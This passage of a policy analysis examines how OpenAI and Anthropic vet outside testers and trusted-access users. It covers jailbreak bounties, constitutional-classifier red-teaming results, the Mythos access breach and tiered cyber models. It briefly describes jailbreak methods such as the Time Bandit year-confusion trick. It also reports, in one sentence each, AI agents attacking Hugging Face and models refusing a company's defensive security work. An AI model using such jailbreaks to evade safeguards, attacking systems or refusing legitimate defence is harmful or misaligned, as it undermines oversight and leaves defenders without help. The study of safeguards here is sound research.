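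Monitoring had two weeks to detect the group's access. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic could log and track the use of its models. Hart concludes that Anthropic was not watching closely enough, because a reporter uncovered the breach. The group chose harmless tasks, so a system that looked only for suspicious prompts would have missed it, but a daily check of the accounts that used Mythos against the people authorised to use it could still have exposed it. Summer Fowler, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), wants logs of outside access to record which model each person used and why. If the vendor had its own authorised Mythos testers, though, a few requests for simple websites might have passed for ordinary evaluation work.

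Bloomberg's wording leaves it unclear whether the worker's contract was still running, although The Next Web describes the person as currently employed. If the evaluation work had ended, closing the account on the last day would have prevented the episode. It would then be a case of what Hurel and colleagues call access that outlasts its purpose.

The other point at which Anthropic could act came once it knew about the group. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that when intruders got into some of the company's sales, personnel and IT systems through outside business software in October, it cut off their access the same day. No date is public for ending the Mythos group's access. Even quick removal would have come late, because the group had apparently been using the model for two weeks before Bloomberg's report.

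Anthropic could also have changed its naming format, since Mercor had confirmed its breach a week before the launch. That would have made this guess wrong, but the new format would have stayed secret only until the next leak, and dozens of organisations needed to know where to find the model.

### A failure of access control or of vetting

Several commentators blame access control. Kyars (2026) argues in a personal blog post that a developer should assume outsiders know where a sensitive system is and make sure that the wrong credentials do not give access to it. Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the security industry has dealt with such failures for 20 years. Ram Varadarajan, whose company Acalvio sells security technology, said the breach required only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess on the first day.

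On the facts Bloomberg reported, they are right. Limiting which models each worker could use would have stopped the group whether the worker was honest, careless or malicious, without either company having to know about the Discord channel. Vetting could have worked only if somebody had asked the right question and received a true answer. If the login was stolen, as PointGuard AI's account implies, vetting would have mattered even less.

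This conclusion depends on the worker having no legitimate reason to use Mythos, and thousands of other people did have one. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" with so many users across the partner companies. At the hypothetical risk per person used in the LLaMA example, the chance of at least one leak among 3,000 users would be about 95 per cent. Lindner also thought it likely that China already had the model, but he inferred this from how easily the group had succeeded, and no evidence for it has emerged. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at RUSI, was more cautious, saying that many people might be able to do what the group did without much technical skill.

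The group of approved users soon grew. By late May, before a government order in June restricted foreigners' access to later models, Glasswing had about 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. An employee with a genuine assignment at any of these organisations could let a friend use Mythos, and a list of permitted users would not prevent it. A developer's only safeguards against such an employee are what the employer knows about its staff, the threat of dismissal, and logs that somebody reads.

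## How OpenAI screens outside testers in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI assesses applicants itself in two schemes, whereas Anthropic relied on a vendor to choose the worker whose access let the Discord group in. OpenAI's biology bounties pay outsiders to break its models' safeguards, and applicants are asked to fill in a short form and sign a confidentiality agreement. Trusted Access for Cyber gives security professionals models that refuse fewer requests, and OpenAI requires individuals to provide an identity document and have a physical login key before admitting them.

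Most members of the cyber scheme look for flaws in software they own or have permission to test, not in OpenAI's models, so they are not red teamers in the strict sense. But OpenAI still has to decide, as it does with red teamers, whether to trust a stranger with a model that will help with things it normally refuses.

### Four biology bounties

OpenAI opened the first bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), participants had to find a universal jailbreak, here a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work from a clean chat, so a tester couldn't gradually weaken the model's refusals over a long conversation. This makes the task harder, but also makes a winning prompt more dangerous, because anyone who obtained it could paste it into a new chat.

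The first person to succeed would win $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial success. OpenAI invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also took applications from researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. They needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message.

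OpenAI has changed the terms three times since.

| Bounty | Task | Top prize | What applicants gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Name, affiliation, track record, 150-word plan |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Ten questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000 | Name, affiliation, track record, 150-word plan |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five biology questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000 | Name, affiliation, experience |
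| Rolling programme, July 2026 | A fixed biosafety challenge, starting with GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | Name, affiliation, experience |

The moderation rule first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). It presumably means that a winning prompt must get past the automated filters as well as the model's own training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited testing to the Codex desktop app and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. People who missed the initial cohort could still get into a later one. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top prize.

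Cyber Security News reported the shorter form when the GPT-5.5 bounty opened, and OpenAI kept it for the rolling programme. It omitted the 150-word plan, which had been the only part about what applicants meant to do. A dishonest applicant could easily write a respectable plan, so OpenAI lost little protection against malice by dropping it. But a plan shows whether an applicant understands the task and gives OpenAI something to compare with their later activity. OpenAI hasn't explained the change. It may have decided that a plan for attacking one model was of little use in a programme that moves from model to model.

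All four agreements require secrecy, and none of the announcements gives an end date for it. As with the Red Teaming Network, participants can't publish what they find unless OpenAI agrees.

### What the biology vetting can protect

OpenAI doesn't say how it vetted the people on its trusted list, or whether it checks criminal records, contacts the employer an applicant names, or asks for an identity document. These announcements also don't include how many people applied, how many OpenAI refused, or whether anyone won.

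The dates suggest that the checks were quick. Applications for the GPT-5 bounty closed on 15 September 2025, and testing began the next day. According to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, testing for GPT-5.5 began five days after applications opened. OpenAI accepted people on a rolling basis, so late applicants may have started later, but it would be hard to fit a full background check on early applicants into that schedule.

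Light checks are easier to defend here because the public could already use the models. An applicant whom OpenAI rejected could still try the same prompts in ChatGPT. Vetting could keep a dangerous person away from the model only if OpenAI gave participants a version with weaker safeguards, and nothing in the announcements suggests that it did.

The vetting can still protect the test questions and help keep a successful jailbreak secret until OpenAI has fixed the weakness. Participants presumably see the questions, and a list of those OpenAI most wants its model to refuse would be of some use to a person planning harm. Both protections depend mainly on the confidentiality agreement, which is hard to enforce against someone who signed it under a false name, so there is good reason to verify the identity of everyone who signs. OpenAI would probably learn a winner's real name when it paid the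 prize, but someone who wanted the questions or the jailbreak method would not need to claim it.

Strict vetting also has a drawback, because a skilled applicant whom OpenAI turns away can still attack the public model. If they find a universal jailbreak, they can post it online without breaking any agreement with the bounty programme. So for a released model, OpenAI probably gains more by admitting many people under an enforceable agreement than by admitting a few it trusts. The balance would be different for an unreleased or helpful-only model, because rejected applicants could not access it.

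OpenAI doesn't restrict all its bounties in this way. Heise online notes that the month before the GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI launched one for data security that anyone could enter. Presumably it restricts the biology bounty because it can't take back a useful answer about a pathogen, whereas it can fix a flaw that exposes private data.

### Why OpenAI began to check who was asking about hacking

In cybersecurity, OpenAI uses vetting to decide who gets a more permissive model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains why. A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from a thief who has stolen it. Because the wording is the same, a model that refuses the thief will also refuse the programmer. OpenAI therefore asks for evidence about the person making the request.

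The scheme began alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity ability under its safety rules. Automated monitors checked all users' traffic and, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, sent high-risk requests to a weaker model. People doing legitimate security work could verify themselves to avoid some of this, and researchers who needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

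In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that it should not decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It proposes instead to use objective criteria, such as the "know your customer" checks banks use to identify their clients, and to automate the decisions over time. This would make the scheme fairer and faster. But a computer can judge whether a passport is genuine much more easily than whether its owner is honest, so an automated scheme will tend to rely on the evidence that is easiest to check.

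OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. The arrangements in November 2026, as OpenAI describes them on its help pages, were these:

| Level | Who can apply | What the user gets | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with the usual safeguards | Usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models | Usual safeguards |
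| Daybreak Red | Organisations, apart from a few exceptions | Fewer refusals on more models, plus models trained for hacking tasks | Fewer refusals |

The tiers differ greatly for the most dangerous work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models complete requests for things like exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack, or ways round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95 per cent. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a completed answer may be wrong. Still, if the figures are roughly right, a criminal who got into Blue would gain little help with advanced attacks, so the checks for Red matter far more.

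### Who gets Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The widely available version will review code and write patches but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

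At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra's full cyber abilities. An OpenAI spokesperson described them as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in the trusted access scheme (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). OpenAI declined to name the testers, so outsiders can't judge how well it chose them.

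The company planned to open these abilities to Blue members next, but in November it was still working on that, and Blue members had Astra only with its usual safeguards. OpenAI has been even more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it released on 5 November and also rated Critical. A Red organisation needs separate approval to use it, although The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI intended to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks.

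### How an individual gets in

Individuals can apply only for Blue, must be at least 18, and need a paid ChatGPT plan. OpenAI also excludes some regions, separately from any check on nationality.

The applicant first secures their account. OpenAI requires two strong sign-in methods, at least one of them a physical security key, a small device that proves its presence cryptographically. A passkey stored on a phone does not count as the physical key. OpenAI then signs the applicant out on every device and turns off passwords and the login codes it sends by email or text message. This blocks the easy ways for a thief to take over the account, but an owner who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

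OpenAI next checks the applicant's identity through Persona, an identity-verification company. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check uses a government identity document, "know your customer" checks and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. The applicant then registers the physical key for use with Daybreak and waits for a decision. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It warns that passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval, and it does not publish how it weighs these factors.

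In August, OpenAI said that individuals would need a physical key from 1 September, and its help pages later gave existing members until 1 October. So some verified members could sign in with weaker methods during the first months of the scheme.

### How an organisation gets in

When an organisation applies, a representative fills in a form about it and the security work it wants to do. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona emails the contact named on the form to carry out a "know your business" check, which establishes that the company is real and who is behind it. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, and tells the organisation whether it may use Blue, Red or both. OpenAI doesn't disclose what the suitability checks involve, although they are the part of the process most likely to detect a genuine company with bad intentions.

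After approval, an administrator at the organisation still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and OpenAI advises leaving it off for everyone else. Red members must use single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's system and lose access when the employer closes their account. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also accepts requests from software only if they come from network addresses on an approved list. This limits the damage if someone steals an API key, the string of characters that lets a program use the model. OpenAI lists no such default for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so a stolen key for that model might work from anywhere unless the customer adds its own restriction.

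OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of the application page, gives the legal terms in English. An organisation may give access only to staff with a valid need for it, and may not share or sell it. The organisation must report suspected misuse immediately. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party suffers harm because someone broke the terms, which gives it a financial reason to watch its own staff.

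Even so, OpenAI depends on the organisation to know its staff, much as Anthropic depended on its vendor. The terms refer to user accounts that OpenAI has approved, but the company does not say that every employee goes through an identity check. The application page mentions checking the identity document of the person who submits the form, but that person may be a manager who will never use the model.

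### Monitoring and removal

OpenAI keeps monitoring members after it admits them. Classifiers look for signs of abuse, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI has also warned that it may limit permissive models where it can't see how people use them, such as when a customer has arranged for it to keep no data. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

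Under the terms for organisations, OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. An individual who turns off the account protections or no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval, and must repeat the identity check and pass another review to regain it. OpenAI tells members who fail verification that its support staff can't overturn the decision or provide details about the checks behind it. Some of this secrecy makes sense, since a fraudster could use an explanation to prepare a better application, but an honest researcher who is rejected by mistake has no obvious way to show the error.

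OpenAI admits that a technical fault affected its verification process, and says that after fixing it, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised and told their owners to apply again, without promising to readmit them. It hasn't said how many people this affected, or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed.

### What an identity check stops and what it misses

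A document check makes it harder to join under an invented name. If OpenAI keeps a record of people it has banned, the check can also stop them from rejoining with a new email address.

It is much less effective against a person who misuses access under their real name, as the worker in the Mythos case apparently did. OpenAI accepts that its measures won't prevent all misuse and relies on them alongside its other safeguards.

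A verified member can also share or sell an account. A buyer would need the physical key to sign in, but the member could mail it to them. Biometric Update distinguishes identity proofing, which links a person to an account when they join, from the key, which protects the account at later logins. Neither prevents a dishonest member from deliberately giving someone else access.

Someone can also avoid OpenAI's check by using a false identity to get a job at an approved organisation. In July 2024 the chief executive of KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to recognise deception, said it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. The applicant used the stolen identity of a real American and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 checked references and held four video interviews, in which the applicant's face matched the photograph. It also ran a background check,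 which came back clean because it examined the real person's record.

KnowBe4 sent the new employee a laptop, which began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. The company's monitoring detected this, and its security team cut the machine off the same evening. The company said it lost no data. Monitoring caught someone whom every check before hiring had missed, but partly because the intruder acted immediately and clumsily. A patient intruder who did the job properly for a few months might have been given far more access, which at a Daybreak Red customer could include a model that writes exploits.

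A document check with a live comparison of the applicant's face, repeated when the laptop arrived, would have made this fraud harder. OpenAI could ask the few customers' employees who will use Red models to pass the same check it already requires of individuals who want the much weaker Blue tier. The burden would be small compared with the risk, and OpenAI would no longer have to rely entirely on its customers' hiring.

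### The researchers a form may exclude

The best jailbreakers may lack the credentials sought in these schemes. Breaking a model's safeguards often takes patience and an odd imagination more than a degree. heise online describes a technique called Time Bandit, in which people confused ChatGPT about what year it was and then, for instance, asked it to write malware for a mathematician living in 1789 who had modern tools. Coming up with this doesn't require an employer or a laboratory. Some skilled jailbreakers also prefer to stay anonymous, and having to give a name and affiliation will put them off.

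Andrew O'Shei, a software developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, makes a related criticism of the cyber scheme in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026). He is concerned about the independent programmers who maintain open-source software. Large companies can afford the contracts and compliance work that come with vetted access, but the volunteers whose code those companies depend on often can't. These volunteers will have to deal with the flaws that other people's AI tools find. O'Shei doesn't discuss jailbreakers, but the objection applies to them too, because in both cases the company selects people partly by their institutional backing, which the most useful person may not have.

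O'Shei nevertheless thinks restricting access is practical. If anyone could use a model that writes working exploits, he argues, people would misuse it faster than the maintainers could review code. Vetting gives defenders time to repair the most important software before similar models become widely available. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, supports the scheme as a user. He says that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had failed to resolve after weeks of intermittent effort, and that fewer needless refusals help authorised researchers keep going. OpenAI published his comment in its own announcement, so it is not independent evidence, but it illustrates why a company might accept some risk from insiders to help defenders.

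Refusing to help defenders can also do harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response. According to Forlini, the models refused, and the company turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Attackers don't have to pass vetting to use such models, so OpenAI's checks slow down only attackers who need its more capable models.

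The case for vetting is therefore strong for the Red models, which will complete nearly all the dangerous requests in OpenAI's test, but weak for the biology bounties, because the model is already public. Anonymous jailbreakers could join the bounties at little extra risk if an independent body verified their identities, so that the confidentiality agreement bound an identifiable person, and withheld them from the public and perhaps from OpenAI too. It is uncertain whether many strong testers would come forward on those terms, though Anthropic's open contests give some idea of what uninvited people can find.

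OpenAI's rule on individuals is harder to justify. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red. An independent researcher with a long record of responsibly reporting flaws can't apply, while a new employee at an approved company may get access in their first week. An employer does provide supervision and can be held liable, but OpenAI could get much of the same protection with an independent researcher by asking for references from companies they have reported flaws to, limiting access to one project, and having a person review the logs.

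## Invited and public attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic has let both selected testers and the public attack the same kind of safeguard, a set of filters called constitutional classifiers. The results are some of the best public evidence on what a developer loses by selecting its testers. To build the filters, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a model generate examples of each, and trains the filters on them. The forbidden content mostly concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

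### The invited round

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic called for applications to a new bounty on HackerOne, which hosts bug bounties for companies. Anthropic's bounty had until then been invitation-only, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including six it had recruited in other ways. The application form asked about experience with jailbreaks and included open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's own models, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the applicants with the highest scores.

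The ethics score, like OpenAI's 150-word plan, was probably weak protection against a dishonest applicant. The paper's account of recruitment mentions no check of identity documents or criminal records. The scores for effort and skill may have been more useful, but fewer than half of those invited did much testing. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

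Testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic explained how the system worked, offered up to $15,000 per report, and usually let testers resubmit once after telling them which answers had passed. Over about two months, the testers sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. One report had seemed to succeed completely only because a programming error let some text through after the filter had flagged it.

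### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by similar filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

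| | Invited round | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Applicants with high scores for effort, skill and ethics | Anyone |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Length | About two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours of testing | 4,720 (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
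| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in all | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first successes; $55,000 paid in all |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The figure of 339 may be too low. Anthropic's chart shows the same number of people passing the first question, so the count may omit everyone who tried it and failed. Anthropic later published the winners' names, but it did not need to know who they were before they started.

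### Why one jailbreak against none proves little

The invited round and the public demonstration used different filters, so their results don't establish that open entry let in talent that screening had kept out. The prototype in the invited round was so strict that it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The demonstration apparently used a later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in Anthropic's tests and was therefore likely easier to get past.

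Replacing a few questions could also have changed the result of the invited round, in which only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest. In the public round, an automatic grader assessed each attempt, which Anthropic says gave entrants much faster feedback than a real attacker would get. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target. The public had only that week, though, compared with two months for the invited testers.

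Luck could explain the difference even if everything else had been equal. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the invited round's 4,720 hours would yield about 1.3 on average, with a 28 per cent chance of none. If we calculate the rate per active participant instead of per hour, the chance of none is about 58 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thinks a method that works on only some of the questions still shows a worrying gap. By his standard, the invited testers found several such gaps.

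Anthropic does not appear to have said whether any of the four successful entrants had applied to the invited round. If it had turned them away, that would be direct evidence that its screening excluded people who could break the safeguards. If it had already invited them, the public round may have added little except a deadline and a better grader.

### Later bounties and who could join

Anthropic went back to invitations in May 2025. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased filters running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic admitted people from the earlier round and took applications from others with experience of red teaming or jailbreaks. It said it limited entry so that staff could respond to reports quickly, and did not cite concerns about outsiders' trustworthiness. On 22 May it moved the participants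 to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

By March 2026 Anthropic had a standing programme with prizes of up to $35,000. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), applicants fill in a form and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. They receive a set of secret biology questions and free use of a model with the same filters as Anthropic's latest public one. Sometimes they also test filters that Anthropic hopes to release. They can say publicly that they take part, but they can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. As with OpenAI's invited biology bounties, the rules mostly protect the questions and the methods.

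*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the filters that bounty participants attacked. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. Anthropic's bounties for two of the models involved, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, were by invitation. Each round had eight questions, and an attack was classed as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

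| Filters | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

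These results make it less likely that open entry explains what happened in 2025. Invited testers found four universal jailbreaks in the earlier design, after an average of 27 hours' work each by their own estimates. Evidently, they could find universal jailbreaks when the filters were less strict than the prototype's.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* emphasises that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the final version after more than 1,700 hours of testing. That is encouraging, but the number of high-risk attacks is small. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two, and testers found one in the final version.

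The third version in the table is more useful for deciding whom to invite. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, but expert red teamers working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A developer relying on the bounty alone would have thought this version safer than it was. Cunningham and colleagues mention the experts' success only in a footnote and don't identify them, though they thank the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for testing various versions.

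The bounty also seems to have had a minor insider problem. Anthropic used to give participants credit to spend on its models, but replaced this with access to a dedicated version, partly to prevent misuse of its platform. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts, they left out participants if the filters refused 5 per cent or less of their queries, because such people might have joined for some other purpose. Someone attacking a filter sets it off often, so usage logs could help identify people who perhaps just wanted a free model, which an application form would be unlikely to reveal.

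In mid-2026 Anthropic added a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, filters detect hacking requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Mythos 5, the related model for restricted use, scores far higher on skills like writing exploits. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, attributes the government's earlier ban on Fable to a jailbreak. It also notes that OpenAI's general bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks.

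Anthropic is stricter with people who use models without the filters. According to a document on its safeguards, Anthropic vets these users manually, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies, and how they protect information. In October 2026 it reorganised its scheme for security professionals into three tiers. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply for the lowest tier, but only organisations can apply for the one that covers authorised attacks. Independent red teamers therefore can't join that tier, although they can attack the filters for a prize. Anthropic vets members of the top tier together with the US government.

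### The Gray Swan agent challenge

In 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute went further towards open entry with a public challenge on AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as databases to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that security researchers from around the world competed for cash on Gray Swan's online platform, the Arena. Here too, paying prizes identifies only the people who claim them.

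The Arena also didn't depend on long-term secrecy. It continuously added submitted attacks to open benchmarks and live leaderboards so that developers could find and fix weaknesses quickly. An open benchmark can leave out attacks that still work, but this arrangement still keeps much less secret than Anthropic's agreement, which covers jailbreaks even after they are fixed.

This is easier to accept when a successful attack exposes nothing real. In one example from the challenge, an assistant shows a user another patient's medical records. Organisers can invent both the patient and the records and still learn whether the assistant would protect a real patient's records. The challenge also covered malicious code, where using invented details helps less because code that works in a contest may also work outside it.

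### How the size of the pool changes the odds

Neither Anthropic nor Gray Swan has published the figures needed to calculate the best number of testers, but we can use a simple model to see what it depends on. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each tester has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking something, as in the LLaMA example, and a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. If testers act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* testers finds the flaw is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

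| Pool | Chance of a leak | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20 testers | 2% | 18% |
| 300 testers | 26% | 95% |
| 150 testers, each half as likely to leak | 7% | 78% |
| 300 testers in 20 groups that think alike | 26% | 18% |

The third row shows vetting that halves each person's risk but also halves the pool to 150, perhaps because some good people are wrongly rejected or don't bother to apply. The chance of a leak falls from 26 to 7 per cent. Cutting the pool to 150 at random would have reduced it to 14 per cent, so only the further drop from 14 to 7 per cent comes from choosing lower-risk people.

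Whether 300 testers are better than 20 depends on how the harm from a leak compares with the benefit of finding the flaw. If the two are equal, the best pool in this model has about 255 people. If the harm is five times the benefit, the best number is 77, and at nine times it is 12. At ten times or more, the developer does best with no outside testers, because each one adds a 1 per cent chance of the benefit and a 0.1 per cent chance of a harm at least ten times as large.

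If a leak would be catastrophic, doing 100 times as much harm as the discovery does good, even 20 testers are a bad idea. This could be the case when the model they are testing will explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. For the expected benefit to match the expected harm, the developer would have to cut each person's chance of leaking from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11,000, and nobody has the records to show that any form of vetting achieves this. Changing what the testers can see would be more realistic.

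But a large pool of testers may still be justified if criminals could use the undiscovered flaw to cause the same catastrophe, because finding it would then also be very valuable. A developer should be most reluctant to add testers when a leak would do much more damage than the flaw itself, as with stolen weights.

The model also assumes that each new tester has an independent chance of success. The last row of the table shows the opposite extreme, in which 300 people form 20 groups and everybody in a group tries the same ideas. The extra 280 people then add risk but find nothing new. Real pools fall between these extremes. Screening can increase the overlap if it favours one kind of background, as OpenAI admitted its choice of GPT-4 testers did. The risk of leaks can overlap too. The artists who opened Sora to the public shared a grievance, and a second person with the same grievance adds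 less to the chance of a leak than the first.

Skill is also very uneven, as the experts outside Anthropic's bounty showed. In this model, one specialist with a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw is as likely to find it as about 22 ordinary testers combined, but adds the leak risk of only one person. A small, carefully chosen group is therefore more attractive, provided the developer can recognise the specialists in advance. An open contest is one way to find them, since it reveals ability that a CV may not.

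### Public models and harmless stand-ins

Testers of a public model have less to leak, and anyone can attack it without an invitation. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its release. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and outsiders can't easily check it. Such a dispute would have been easier to settle in the invited round of 2024, because testers had to submit message identifiers that let staff find the original exchange.

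If 300 strangers attack a public system in the model above, and each is ten times as likely to leak as before, the chance of finding the flaw and the chance of a leak are both about 95 per cent. But if a leak does only a twentieth as much harm as the discovery does good, the developer still keeps 95 per cent of the expected benefit.

Harmless questions can further reduce the damage from a leak. Sharma and colleagues describe the ten questions in the invited round as "non-infohazardous", so a tester who published them would reveal little. The answers were more sensitive, and the paper redacts details in a sample answer from an unprotected model. The first question in the public demonstration, as Willison quotes it, is about precautions to take in some kind of work. A good answer may consist largely of safety advice, but the filters were supposed to block it.

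A developer could go further and make the forbidden subject entirely harmless. Anthropic explains its list of rules with the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. It could train a set of filters to block mustard recipes as well, and invite anyone to try to extract one. Sharma and colleagues say the list can be rewritten to cover new subjects, so this should be feasible. The contest would test only the filters, because the model itself isn't trained to refuse questions about mustard. It might also attract people who are good at extracting recipes but know too little chemistry to judge whether an answer about a weapon is correct.

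A trick that gets a harmless request, such as one for a mustard recipe, past one set of filters might get something much worse past another. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this risk by including, among its four criteria, how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. On this criterion, Anthropic gives the top score to a technique that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A leak can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The zero seems too low if the jailbreak is easy to find, since a criminal could discover it independently even if the tester tells no one.

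The developer can limit this damage by holding the contest before it relies on the filters. Anthropic ran the public demonstration partly to improve its method before using it in its products. If someone had posted the winning jailbreak online that week, Anthropic could have worked on a fix before release, though the same jailbreak might still have succeeded against another company's model.

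## Biology trials in which participants might gain dangerous skills

Anthropic could use harmless questions in its contests because it only wanted to know whether people could get past its filters. In uplift trials, researchers give participants an AI system and measure whether they get better at work that could contribute to a biological weapon. If they do, some participants have gained the ability the researchers were worried about.

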